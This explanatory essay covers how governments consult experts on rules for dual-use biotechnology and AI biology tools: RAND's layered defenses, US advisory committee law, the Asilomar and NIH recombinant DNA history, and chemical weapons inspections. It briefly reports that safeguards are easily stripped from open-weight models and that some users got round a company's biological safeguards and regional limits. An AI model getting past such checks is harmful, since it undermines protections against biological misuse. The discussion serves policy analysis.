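# How governments consult biosecurity and pharmaceutical experts when writing rules for dual-use biotechnology and AI research tools

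## What dual-use biotechnology is, and how regulators take expert advice

Dual-use biotechnology is biological knowledge, material or equipment that people can use to do good, such as making a vaccine, or to do serious harm, such as making a weapon. Governments have written rules for parts of it since the 1970s, and in the 2020s they began writing rules for the AI tools that biologists and drug companies use. The officials who write these rules seldom know enough to judge which experiments are dangerous or how a restriction would affect a laboratory or drug company. They have to ask people who do, and most of those people are the scientists and firms that the rules would bind.

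Vaccine research shows why the two uses are hard to separate. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, describe how researchers measured which mutations in the spike protein of the COVID-19 virus help it escape the immune system, and how AI models trained on protein sequences predicted such escape. Work of this kind sped up vaccines and treatments during the pandemic, but someone who wanted a virus that existing vaccines fail to stop could start from the same results. A regulator therefore cannot solve the problem by banning a technique.

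Biosafety means preventing accidental exposure to dangerous biological material, or its accidental release, while biosecurity means preventing the theft, misuse or deliberate release of such material or of dangerous knowledge. Many precautions help with both. A laboratory that logs every vial and admits only trained staff, for example, will have fewer accidents and fewer thefts. *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* (2026), from GovAI, a research group that studies AI policy, argues that assessments of AI and biology have concentrated on deliberate misuse, which is rarer but often more severe, at the expense of accidents, which are frequent but usually smaller. The distinction affects whom a government should consult. Working biologists and laboratory safety officers know how accidents happen, while intelligence services and weapons specialists, who cannot speak freely, hold most of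 the knowledge about what attackers want.

Two kinds of AI model are used in biology. A biological design tool is trained on biological data, such as protein or DNA sequences, and predicts or designs proteins, genomes or other biological molecules. The best-known example is AlphaFold, which predicts a protein's shape from its sequence. A general-purpose AI model, such as a chatbot or an agent that carries out tasks on its own, handles many subjects, including biology. Chatbots can explain a method or find the fault in a failed experiment, so the usual worry about them is uplift, meaning how much better people do at a task with an AI tool than with their other resources. The worry about design tools is more that a skilled user might make something not found in nature. Agents make this distinction less clear. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), published by the Frontier Model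 Forum on behalf of the large AI developers, points out that an agent may run several biological tools in sequence for a user who could not operate them alone.

### Where a rule can apply

Between an idea and a finished organism lie several points at which a government can set a rule:

- Research funding. A funder can refuse to pay for an experiment or attach conditions to its grants.
- Publication. An author, editor or funder can hold back a method or a result, but only beforehand, as nobody can recall a published paper.
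- Physical materials. A government can control who holds dangerous pathogens, as the US select agent programme does, or have the makers of DNA check orders and customers.
- Training data. The developers of Evo 2, a model of DNA sequences, left out viruses known to infect humans. Other researchers later trained it further on data from 110 such viruses and, Chan and colleagues report, recovered a modest ability to identify variants that evade immunity.
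- The model. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the biologist Steph Guerra says that her team found it trivial and cheap to strip such safeguards from open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.
- The user's access. Under managed access, a provider gives a tool or dataset only to users it has checked, with more access for those with a shown need. Holders of human genome data already work this way to protect privacy.

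The strictest US rules cover physical materials. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), no single federal law covers biosafety and biosecurity, and only the select agent programme, which applies to certain agents and toxins, carries enforceable legal penalties. A White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk research exempts purely computational work unless an "entity of concern", such as a listed country, takes part. A second policy, from November 2026, requires anyone who receives federal life-sciences funding to buy made-to-order DNA from certified suppliers. Its duties fall on suppliers and their customers, not necessarily on the developers of AI models. Congress has passed no broad law on AI, so safeguards on the models themselves still depend mostly on frameworks that the companies wrote.

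### Why RAND's researchers want several layers

In August 2026 RAND (2026), a US research organisation, published *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era*, with Guerra as lead author. The report examines the worst-case attack, which RAND defines as at least ten times the scale of the COVID-19 pandemic. RAND traces the steps an attacker would have to take and looks for safeguards that would hinder each one.

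The paper identifies nine measures. Three, including safeguards for openly released models and managed access programmes, limit access to dangerous information and AI tools. One extends the screening of products and customers to more of the materials that an attacker would need. Two concern detection: monitoring the use of AI models in real time, and sharing warning signs among companies, agencies and governments. The other three are early warning of an outbreak, attribution (working out who caused it) and rapid response. The paper classes these three as deterrence because an attacker who expects the attack to fail or be traced has less reason to try.

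The argument for having all nine is that attackers differ. A lone individual with little money or training may give up if they cannot get the DNA or the instructions. A state weapons programme has its own experts and suppliers, and Guerra says that model safeguards alone will not slow it down; the prospect of early detection and attribution might. Detection also catches patterns that no single gatekeeper can see. Homeland Security Newswire, summarising the report, describes a person who tries several AI models, sends queries to several DNA suppliers and buys materials from separate vendors. Each contact looks ambiguous until somebody combines the records.

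Layered safeguards add more protection when they fail for different reasons. Suppose two safeguards each stop nine attackers in ten. If their failures are unrelated, one attacker in a hundred gets past both. If the skill that beats one also beats the other, one in ten still gets through, and the second safeguard adds nothing. RAND's mix of access limits, detection and deterrence is a sensible response because each takes different skills to defeat. However, some of it will take years to build, and RAND concedes that several measures lose their effect if the United States acts alone.

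Experts consulted by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) also favoured layered controls that span AI models and biological materials. They warned that uplift is hard to measure because biological data are uncertain and laboratory work depends on unwritten skill. The agreement among specialists therefore rests more on judgement than on measured effects, and it leaves open how strict each layer should be.

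### The sum and the two errors

Strictness has a price, and the question for any single rule comes down to a sum:

net value = expected harm avoided − compliance cost − benefits lost or delayed

The expected harm a rule avoids is the fall in the probability of a disaster multiplied by the disaster's size. COVID-19 killed about 7 million people by the confirmed count, so an event ten times as large would kill 70 million. A rule that cut the yearly chance of such an event from 10 in 10,000 to 8 in 10,000 would save 14,000 lives a year on average. If the true cut were only from 10 to 9.9 in 10,000, it would save 700. If the same rule also delayed by two months, each year, one drug that would save 5,000 lives a year, about 830 people a year would die because of the delay. The rule would then be well worth having on the first estimate but would do more harm than good on the second. No past record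 can show which estimate is right, because nobody has yet caused a pandemic on purpose, so officials have to ask experts.

The people who know each term best tend to have a stake in it. Firms know what compliance costs, but they have a reason to overstate it, or to understate it when they already comply and their smaller rivals do not. Researchers know which work would stop, but that work is their own. Biosecurity specialists know the threats, but they gain funding and standing as alarm grows. Even when everyone is honest, the choice of whom to consult can bias the advice. In Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), Guerra said that much of the biological data held by drug companies is proprietary, so access to it is already restricted, and that she is more concerned about open data and tools, including those from universities. A government that consulted only drug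 companies about limits on open datasets would hear from those with the least to lose from the limits.

Any rule that sorts people or projects can block legitimate work or miss dangerous work. Making a given test stricter reduces misses but blocks more legitimate work. Because attackers are so rare, even a low error rate can stop many honest customers. If one customer in 100,000 means harm and a check catches every attacker but wrongly stops 1% of everyone else, it stops about 1,000 honest customers for each attacker. Reducing both errors at once takes better information about users, and that is the main attraction of managed access.

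In September 2026 the AI company Anthropic reported that some users had got round its models' biological safeguards, including limits on access from certain regions. The Congressional Research Service notes that Anthropic called these people "working scientists" and did not assert that they intended harm. The safeguards failed, but they may also have been blocking ordinary research, so the case shows how hard it can be to tell whether safeguards are too weak or too strict.

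Officials also hear more about one error than the other. A scientist who loses a project complains and can point to a specific loss, but risky work that the rules miss goes unnoticed unless something goes wrong. *The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), by a University of Virginia researcher, describes a suggestion from the US National Academies, which advise the government on science, for how to avoid guessing too early. A government would decide in advance which restriction to impose if a particular capability appears, instead of imposing blanket restrictions based on hypothetical risks. Experts would then have a narrower question to answer, which is whether the capability exists.

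### Advisory committees and the law that governs them

The most formal way for a government to consult outside experts is through an advisory committee, a standing body that advises but does not decide. Its members hear the same evidence, debate it and make a joint recommendation, which suits questions of judgement such as how much risk an experiment may carry.

In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs federal advisory committees. Congress passed it because committees had multiplied without consistent or open procedures. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024), in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, quote a Senate report's concern about "subjective influence not in the public interest" on federal decision-makers. Under the Act, committees may only advise federal officials, who make the decisions. A committee's membership must be "fairly balanced in terms of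 the points of view represented" and suited to its task. The regulations in force since December 2025 (eCFR, *Federal Advisory Committee Management*, 2025) direct agencies to consider the groups that a recommendation would affect and to appoint people with relevant qualifications when the subject is technical.

The rules on openness are more specific. An agency must announce a committee meeting in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, at least seven days ahead and hold it where the public can attend. Anyone may file a written statement. The committee must keep detailed minutes, and the public can see its records without making a freedom-of-information request.

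Open meetings are difficult for biosecurity because experts sometimes need to discuss information hazards, meaning knowledge that could enable harm if it spread. Companies also have trade secrets to protect. The Act allows closed sessions for such matters. The federal officer in charge must cite a specific legal exemption, the head of the agency must approve in writing, and the public notice must give the reason. The committee must still keep minutes and publish a summary of its closed work at least once a year. Closed sessions let a virologist say exactly which step in a method is dangerous, but they also prevent outsiders from testing the advice and spotting errors or conflicts of interest.

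Requiring balance protects a committee less than it might seem. The Act itself contains no conflict-of-interest rules, according to *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a guide from ACUS, the government's adviser on administrative procedure. The limits come from separate ethics laws and from the agency's own review of members' interests. Agencies must also guard a committee's independence from the official who appoints it, yet that official can generally dismiss members at will. At the Environmental Protection Agency, the Trump and Biden administrations each removed science advisers and said they were undoing the other side's interference. The agency's head dismissed members of an air-quality panel during the first Trump administration, his successor under President Biden replaced the members of two panels in 2021, and the agency removed the members of both again in January 2025, according to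 NPR's *Why members of two of EPA's influential science advisory committees were let go* (2025).

A government can also do without advisory committees. US federal agencies had 1,021 of them in the 2023 financial year. The second Trump administration has since ended more than 100 that dealt with science, according to a *Nature* count cited in Texas Public Radio's *Trump cuts to science advisory boards have long-lasting consequences, researchers say* (2026). These included a long COVID committee of 14 experts, which never met. The White House called the dissolved committees "redundant, unnecessary, or ineffective".

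### Advice outside the Act

Most other ways of consulting fall outside the Act, and officials who are short of time have good, lawful reasons to prefer them. The exceptions listed in the eCFR include workshops and meetings that seek individual views instead of a consensus, meetings with trade associations that already have a position, public comment on draft rules, and groups made up entirely of federal employees. National Academies committees are also exempt from most of the Act, but an agency may use their advice only if it did not manage or control the committee.

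The earliest step is a request for information, in which the agency publishes open questions before it has a draft and anyone may reply. This is cheap and good at turning up problems that nobody in the agency had thought of. But replying takes time and staff, which favours large companies and organised campaigns over university laboratories. The agency also has no duty to answer the replies.

Public comment on a draft rule is the best way to find a definition that covers harmless work or a deadline that no supplier can meet, because it gives people a precise text to criticize. US agencies must also respond to significant comments when they issue the final rule, and a court can enforce this requirement. By the comment stage, though, officials have usually committed to the main design. Comments are also public, so nobody can safely use one to explain how an attacker would evade the rule. The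 procedure has a large gap in biology because US law exempts matters relating to grants, so an agency can often set conditions on research money without asking for comment.

Workshops let specialists from different fields work on a problem together. RAND's *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (2026) describes one that RAND and Helena held over two days in January 2026. The 22 participants, who worked in small teams, included AI researchers, biotechnology and industry leaders, biosecurity experts and ethicists. In May the organisers brought together 15 people to turn the resulting ideas into implementation plans, with measures of success and the resources each would need. RAND lists only policy expertise for that second meeting, in biosecurity, health security, AI, national security and foreign affairs. Such a group knows how agencies work but is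 less well placed to say what a measure would cost a laboratory. Workshops are generally open to this weakness because whoever issues the invitations, whether an agency or a contractor it has commissioned, shapes the result, and no law requires a balanced group.

When a rule depends on technical detail, governments often write the standard with industry. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), for example, works with companies and other interested parties on standards for DNA screening. The companies know what their software can detect and what a check costs per order, and they can revise a standard faster than an agency can revise a regulation. The risk is regulatory capture, in which a rule comes to serve the regulated industry, or its largest firms, instead of the public. A standard that matches what the leading firms already do costs them nothing and may shut out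 newcomers. Such a standard may still be good even though it benefits those firms, so someone without a stake in it has to test whether the checks work.

Governments can also hire experts. Guerra went from a doctorate in cancer research to the White House science office and then to NIST, where she built up the government's capacity to test AI models for national security weaknesses. She recalls seeing models give fluent, useful answers to questions about biological attacks and concluding that the government needed to do much more to track the risk. Unlike outside commenters, an embedded specialist can see confidential material and is present when colleagues draft the text. However, there are too few such specialists to cover every field. Their laboratory knowledge becomes dated, and some leave, as Guerra did for RAND. Officials who expect to work for a regulated company next may also be lenient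 with it.

### Five questions for comparing rules

Each method has a different weakness, so counting the experts a government consulted is a poor way to judge the quality of the advice. Five questions work better, and they apply equally well to the laboratory rules of the 1970s and the AI-access rules of 2026.

1. Whom did the government ask, and which affected people did it leave out?
2. At what stage did it ask: before officials had a draft, when they had one, or after the rule had taken effect?
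3. Who decided, and could that person or body reject the advice?
4. How did officials handle secrets and interests, meaning information hazards, trade secrets and the stakes that advisers had in the outcome?
5. What did the rule cost, and what did it prevent?

The last question is the hardest to answer fairly, because a rule's burdens leave records, such as a cancelled project or a late shipment, while an attack it prevented leaves none. The available evidence of a rule's benefits is indirect. It consists of accidents before and after the rule, suspicious orders that a supplier refused, and the results of tests in which researchers deliberately try to get past a safeguard.

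## Recombinant DNA: scientists draft their own rules, 1974 to 2019

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining pieces from different organisms. Talbot (1983), an official at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), explains the method in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*. A researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA from a bacterium, and joins it to DNA from another species. The researcher then puts the new loop into a bacterium, which copies the foreign gene every time it divides. Biologists can use this method to study a gene, and drug companies can use it to make human hormones in bacteria. The same method might also give a harmless bacterium the gene for a toxin.

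Scientists themselves raised the alarm about recombinant DNA. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus into a kind of bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus could make human cells resemble tumour cells. Colleagues objected, and after months of discussion he postponed the experiment. According to *Impacts of Applied Genetics*, a study for Congress by the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA, 1981), participants at a research conference in June 1973 voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards. Only a narrow majority wanted to publish the request in the journal *Science*. The Academy appointed a committee chaired by Berg.

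### The 1974 letter and the Asilomar meeting

In July 1974 the committee published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore, Boyer et al., 1974), asking scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. The first would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second would join DNA from animal viruses, including viruses that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee also asked NIH to appoint advisers to write guidelines and called for an international meeting. It had hardly any data and admitted that its concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

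The pause had no legal force, and many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* records that everyone observed it. The insulin maker Eli Lilly also stopped its work.

About 150 people from 15 countries met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. Most were molecular biologists, though some lawyers, journalists and company researchers also came. The organisers limited the discussion to safety. The participants had to decide whether the pause should end and, if so, on what conditions.

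A draft of the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) said that most work could resume if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, on a scale of minimal, low, moderate and high. The participants rated work with DNA from warm-blooded animals as moderate because it might contain viruses that infect people, and most work with DNA from cold-blooded animals as low. They thought a few experiments were too dangerous for any existing laboratory, such as copying the genes of highly dangerous pathogens or growing very large cultures that could make harmful products.

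The participants also agreed to start with strict standards and adjust them as they learned more. This mattered because they knew their understanding was limited. According to the draft, the molecular biologists who would build the new organisms did not usually do the research on infection or ecology needed to judge the danger.

### How the NIH rules worked

NIH had set up its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after Asilomar ended. In August 1975, 48 biologists signed a petition complaining that one of the committee's drafts was much laxer than the Asilomar standards. The committee produced a stricter draft in December. NIH director Donald Fredrickson put that draft before a public meeting of scientists, lawyers and philosophers, sent questions back to the committee, and issued the guidelines in June 1976.

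The guidelines gave each type of experiment a level of physical containment, meaning equipment and procedures that keep organisms inside the laboratory. Each level added requirements to those of the level below it.

| Level | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| P1 | Good laboratory practice, trained staff, decontaminated waste |
| P2 | Warning signs, no public access, safety cabinets for some operations |
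| P3 | Air flowing inward through the whole laboratory, filters on vacuum lines |
| P4 | Air locks, showers, decontaminated exhaust air, and airtight cabinets with built-in gloves |

Each experiment also had a level of biological containment, which means using organisms that are unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. Most researchers used K-12, a laboratory strain of the gut bacterium *E. coli*. For riskier work, NIH required weakened versions of K-12, such as bacteria that sunlight and bile acids kill or that need a nutrient scarce in nature. Talbot calls biological containment a major advance from Asilomar. Unlike a sealed room, it still works after someone accidentally lets the bacteria out.

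By OTA's account, the guidelines prohibited six kinds of experiment unless NIH granted an exception:

- making recombinant DNA from certain pathogens;
- making recombinant DNA that contains genes for toxins that harm vertebrates;
- creating certain plant pathogens;
- giving drug resistance to microbes that cause disease;
- releasing any organism with recombinant DNA into the environment on purpose;
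- growing more than 10 litres of culture, unless the DNA was well understood and free of harmful sequences.

Any institution that took NIH funds for recombinant DNA work had to follow these rules in all such work, including projects NIH did not fund, or NIH could suspend its grants. Under the 1976 version, the scientist in charge chose the precautions, and the institution's biosafety committee and an NIH office reviewed the experiment before it began. Other federal agencies adopted the same rules for the research they funded.

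### Drug companies and the 10-litre limit

The rules did not apply to companies that took no NIH money. When Fredrickson met some 30 industry representatives in June 1976, they were reluctant to promise to comply, mainly because they feared for their trade secrets. In 1977 a committee of federal agencies concluded that existing law could not cover all the research and recommended a new law. Members of Congress introduced 16 bills that year, but none reached the floor of either house.

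In May 1979 the advisory committee voted nine to six, with six abstentions, to support mandatory compliance for institutions without NIH funding. Joseph Califano, the health secretary, went ahead with a voluntary scheme instead, and NIH added it to the guidelines in January 1980. Companies could register their biosafety committees with NIH and ask for advice. They could also find out in advance whether NIH would have to make a document public and, if so, withdraw it. Fifty-one companies had registered by 1983.

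OTA identified two reasons for a company to comply with the guidelines. A court would probably use them as the standard of care in a negligence case, and Congress might still pass a law. But NIH could not penalise a company that broke the guidelines. Patricia King, a lawyer on the advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds" because the committee approved projects it had no authority over.

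Of all the rules, the 10-litre limit mattered most to industry. Irving Johnson, Eli Lilly's vice-president of research, put the industry's case in *Human Insulin from Recombinant DNA Technology* (1983). Lilly made insulin from the pancreases of pigs and cattle, a by-product of the meat trade. The US supply of pancreases fell sharply between 1970 and 1975, while the number of Americans using insulin was growing by 5 to 6% a year. In September 1978 Lilly and its partner Genentech, a new Californian company, announced that they had made human insulin in *E. coli*, but they could not produce it commercially in 10-litre vessels.

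Irving Johnson said that people at Asilomar had settled on 10 litres because it was about the most that ordinary laboratory centrifuges could handle. He added that few of those present knew industrial fermentation and that a larger volume of a safe organism is no more dangerous than a small one. That last point is correct if the organism is known to be safe. If it might not be, an accident with a larger volume could expose more people, which is why the Asilomar draft had treated large-scale work as riskier.

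According to Johnson, Lilly asked for an exception in June 1979, the advisory committee recommended approval in September, and the NIH director allowed vessels of 150 litres a month later. OTA also dates the committee's first reviews of industrial projects to September 1979. In 1980, NIH allowed 2,000 litres after committee representatives and NIH officials had inspected the plant and Lilly had submitted detailed specifications for its equipment and monitoring. In January of that year, an advocacy group wrote to the health secretary asking for no more exceptions until somebody had tested, among other things, what happens when large quantities of recombinant organisms enter the sewers.

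OTA's account supports Johnson's complaint that the committee lacked expertise, but that gap also weakens the approvals Lilly received. The committee had no fermentation expert until January 1981, after NIH had approved 2,000 litres. At its March 1980 meeting, members were unsure which safety regulations already covered the drug industry's fermentation plants. Lilly's engineers knew far more about large vessels than the reviewers did, so the reviewers had to rely on Lilly for much of the assurance that its plans were safe.

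The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Lilly's human insulin in 1982, which Junod (2007), the agency's historian, calls the world's first recombinant DNA drug. By early 1983 Lilly was routinely using 10,000-gallon fermentors, which hold almost 3,800 times the original limit.

### Why NIH loosened the rules

By the end of 1977 many scientists believed that they had overestimated the risk. OTA cites three pieces of evidence:

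- Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, who had run experiments on K-12, told NIH that using the strain posed no danger to people.
- A workshop of infectious-disease experts at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 agreed that K-12 was harmless and that adding recombinant DNA could not turn it into a pathogen.
- Other experiments suggested that bacteria and higher organisms already exchange genes in nature, so the technique was less novel than people had thought.

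Scientists circulated these findings, some still in draft, while lobbying against the bills in Congress, so politicians received the evidence from people who wanted a particular outcome. The Falmouth finding deserves more trust than the lobbying around it because it came from specialists in infection, whose expertise the molecular biologists at Asilomar had said they lacked.

NIH issued looser guidelines in December 1978 and then revised them about every three months. By 1981 researchers could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of containment. In July 1981 NIH exempted most work with the E. coli strain K-12 from the guidelines.

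Experience supported these changes. Talbot wrote in 1983 that thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard. If a million independent trials cause no harm, the rate of harm is probably below about three in a million. This record is good evidence about the common experiments, especially those done after the precautions were relaxed. It cannot settle the risk of work with toxin genes or dangerous pathogens, which the rules had mostly prevented, and it could miss a slow or subtle harm that nobody was looking for.

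The committee did not accept every proposal to relax the guidelines. In April 1981 two scientists, Allan Campbell and David Baltimore (a signer of the 1974 letter), proposed turning them into a voluntary code without penalties. According to Judith Johnson's 1982 briefing for Congress, *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a working group rejected the idea, and in February 1982 the full committee voted 17 to 3 for a rival plan that simplified the rules but kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

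### How the public gained seats

The first committee consisted entirely of scientists. It asked for lay members, and NIH appointed two in 1976, a professor of government and a bioethicist. In December 1978, Califano expanded the committee to 25 voting members, at least six of whom had to come from fields such as law, public policy, the environment and public health. At least a fifth of each local biosafety committee had to come from outside the institution and represent the surrounding community.

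Califano also let anyone propose a change to the guidelines. NIH published each proposal at least 30 days before a committee meeting, the committee debated it in public, and NIH then announced its decision.

A case in Cambridge, Massachusetts, suggests that lay people could contribute more than some scientists expected. Irving Johnson, for example, thought they would have to rely heavily on the scientists. In 1976 the city council halted higher-risk work at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology while a citizens' board studied it. The board included a nurse, an engineer, a social worker and the owner of a heating-oil business, none of whom knew anything about recombinant DNA beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, it recommended letting the research continue under the NIH guidelines with a few extra restrictions, and the council agreed.

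### From laboratory safety to gene therapy

As recombinant DNA became routine, the committee's work changed. In 1984 the staff of a congressional subcommittee urged it to stop reviewing projects without NIH funding and wanted regulators such as the Environmental Protection Agency to do more. By October 1990 its agenda included gene therapy, in which doctors put genes into patients' cells, and further revisions to the rules on large-scale work (NIH, *Minutes of the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee*, 1990).

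This brought the committee into a field where the FDA already had legal power. In the late 1990s NIH gave up its power to approve human gene-transfer experiments and left that decision to the FDA, though the committee continued to discuss the experiments. In 2019 NIH replaced the committee with one that advises on emerging biotechnologies more generally.

### Is Asilomar a good model?

Admirers of Asilomar point to its speed. Less than two years passed between the 1974 letter and the NIH guidelines, whereas Congress debated the subject for longer and passed no law. The scientists also had good technical ideas, above all biological containment, and they expected to be wrong about some of the risks. OTA thought the system as a whole could be a valuable precedent for other technologies. Its one major criticism was that the public had little say at the start. Developers of biological design tools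 have since made voluntary commitments that follow a similar approach.

Critics first point to who attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, notes that few women were there, nearly everyone was white, and nobody came from China or the global South. The attendees also wanted to resume their research. Alexander Capron, a lawyer at the meeting, told Michigan Public (2025) that worries about danger had prompted it, but that most of those present were excited about the research ahead. Cobb adds that they accepted rules because they feared the government would otherwise impose harsher ones.

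Some of the scientists had a financial interest that the others did not know about. Shortly before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco, had secretly sought a patent on a key technique. Its inventors, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, had signed the 1974 letter. Cobb thinks that if the news had come out in time, the effort would have looked like a way of getting rich.

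Relying on a narrow group was reasonable for a temporary pause. The participants ran the laboratories, so an agreement among them could take effect at once. OTA judged that involving the public in the first draft would probably have slowed the process, at a time when biologists' eagerness to use the technique already threatened self-regulation. A narrow group was less reasonable for the permanent rules, since NIH had more than a year after Asilomar to widen its committee and added only one lay member before issuing them.

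The agenda was narrow too, leaving out biological weapons, apparently because a 1972 treaty had banned them. Yet the Soviet Union was building a secret weapons programme at the time, and Cobb writes that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved. The advisory committee also relied on the treaty in June 1982, when it voted against adding a ban on weapons work to the guidelines. Such a ban would hardly have stopped a foreign government that was already breaking a treaty. The omission did more harm by shaping later institutions, which dealt with biosafety but not biosecurity. The US government later created a separate body, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, to advise on deliberate misuse.

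The Asilomar organisers also decided not to take up moral questions, although the few lawyers present raised some of them. In 1980 the leaders of three national religious organisations complained to the president that no government body was dealing with the ethics of genetic engineering. A presidential commission took up the subject, and its report *Splicing Life* (1982) examined the engineering of human beings more than seven years after Asilomar. Setting these questions aside made agreement on safety possible, but it also meant that scientists had defined the problem before anyone else could ask whether some of the research should happen at all.

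In *Taking responsibility*, an essay for Asilomar's fiftieth anniversary, Hurlbut (2025) argues that the conference's legacy is the idea that scientists should govern themselves, which protected their autonomy in the short run but eventually led to public distrust. The history of the guidelines only partly supports him. Critics did attack the first draft as self-serving, but the government responded by opening up the committee, and by the early 1980s hardly anyone was proposing new state or local laws on recombinant DNA.

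The organisers of the Spirit of Asilomar, an anniversary meeting in February 2025, tried to correct the faults of the original meeting. More than 300 people came, and Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns* lists regulators, social scientists, artists and 60 younger leaders among them. The agenda covered biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells, the release of engineered organisms and public involvement.

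The wider meeting produced no common rules. Participants published 27 "entreaties", or requests for consideration, each supported by at least a tenth of the attendees. The organisers had listed gain-of-function research as a topic, but participants discussed it little and did not debate the genetic engineering of human embryos. Cobb, who took part, regards the entreaties as starting points and does not count the lack of agreement as a failure. A comparison with 1975 is somewhat unfair, because the first meeting had one question to settle and the people who could carry out the answer were in the room. Still, the 2025 meeting shows that a broad guest list does not by itself produce a decision. The original process reached a decision by having a small group write temporary rules, and gained a broad membership later, when a larger group revised them.

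### Answers to the five questions

NIH first consulted molecular biologists and added other specialists late. Its advisory committee's charter did not require plant experts until September 1976, after the guidelines had come out. It did not require occupational health specialists until December 1978, although laboratory workers were the people most exposed.

Scientists helped define the problem before there was a draft, but the wider public did not see the text until February 1976, when it was nearly finished. From December 1978, the public could comment on every major change before NIH decided on it.

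The NIH director usually made the decisions, and he had to find that each action posed "no significant risk to health or the environment". The health secretary could overrule the committee's advice, as Califano did on mandatory compliance. OTA saw a conflict in this arrangement because NIH exists to promote research, and its director said in 1980 that the agency should avoid becoming a regulator.

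NIH balanced scientists who had a stake in the research with committee members who had none, which worked reasonably well. Its protection of trade secrets worked less well, because the committee reviewed industrial applications in closed session and some of its most sceptical members, who objected to the secrecy, stayed away.

OTA could document only modest drawbacks to the rules. Two European groups gained about a year's head start on copying hepatitis B genes while the US rules prohibited it, and some drug companies lost time building better containment. The benefits are harder to show, because K-12 proved harmless and no known accident hurt anyone. The committee did stop at least one potentially dangerous experiment. The applicant had not mentioned that the species supplying the DNA could make a potent neurotoxin, but a committee member who knew the species noticed. After November 1980,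 about 97% of permitted experiments no longer went to a federal reviewer, so a local committee would usually have had to catch such an omission.

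## Drug and chemical companies in the weapons treaties: one inspection system built, one abandoned

Eli Lilly let NIH officials inspect its insulin plant because it wanted permission to use larger vessels. Governments that want to search factories for weapons work have less to offer, since nearly all the companies they would inspect are innocent and need nothing from them. Two arms-control treaties ran into this problem. The Chemical Weapons Convention, finished in 1992, has given international inspectors the right to enter chemical plants since it took effect in 1997. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. From 1995 to 2001 its members negotiated a protocol, a binding addition to the treaty, that would have created them, but the talks collapsed when the United States rejected the text.

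### How the chemical treaty checks companies

Many ingredients of chemical weapons also go into ordinary products. The treaty therefore lets members make toxic chemicals for peaceful purposes and sets stricter controls where the danger is greater and the commercial use smaller. It lists the most important chemicals in three schedules:

- Schedule 1 covers weapons such as sarin and mustard gas, which have almost no peaceful use. Members may make only small amounts, for purposes such as medical research and testing protective equipment.
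- Schedule 2 covers chemicals that industry uses on a modest scale. Thiodiglycol, for example, goes into inks and dyes but is one step away from mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk, such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that manufacturers now use to make plastics.

Companies report their work with these chemicals to their own government, which sends a declaration to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). Plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals must also report. OPCW inspectors visit some of the declared plants and can compare what goes in with what comes out, so a company would have to explain any missing tonnes.

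The duty to report reaches well beyond chemical manufacturers. *Implementation of the Chemical Weapons Convention in Australia*, an early account by the country's foreign ministry, counts about 60 sites, including plants that made foam and fabric with Schedule 2 flame retardants. Inspections in Australia took two to four days. A member country that suspects a violation can also demand a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not.

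### How chemical firms came to accept inspection

*Approaching an "End-Game" in the Negotiation of the BWC Protocol* (2000), by the Australian defence scientist Mathews, describes chemical companies' first formal meeting with the treaty's negotiators, in June 1987. Most of the company representatives were "in a state of shock" at how much they would have to report and how much inspectors could see. They feared for their trade secrets, especially unpatented know-how. According to Mathews, the two sides came to understand each other over later meetings. The companies eventually pledged their support, and their suggestions made the treaty more workable and less of a burden on them.

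Much of the progress came between the formal meetings. After a German proposal in 1988, most of the countries involved surveyed their own production of the relevant chemicals. IDSA (2012), an Indian defence research institute, credits Pugwash, an international organisation of scientists, with giving negotiators and industry experts an informal place to discuss problems not ready for negotiation. At a conference of governments and companies in Canberra in 1989, the world's chemical industry gave its full support to a ban.

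Governments also tried out the inspections before they agreed on the rules. Mathews counts about 70 trial inspections of chemical plants, and in June 1991 Pugwash held a meeting to compare the results. Britain tested harder cases by staging practice challenge inspections at military sites, including a nuclear weapons store. From these it developed managed access, in which the host and the inspectors negotiate what the inspectors may see. (AI companies use the term for access in which the provider checks who its users are.) A host may cover equipment or withhold a document, but it must make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question in another way. US chemical companies helped write these rules.

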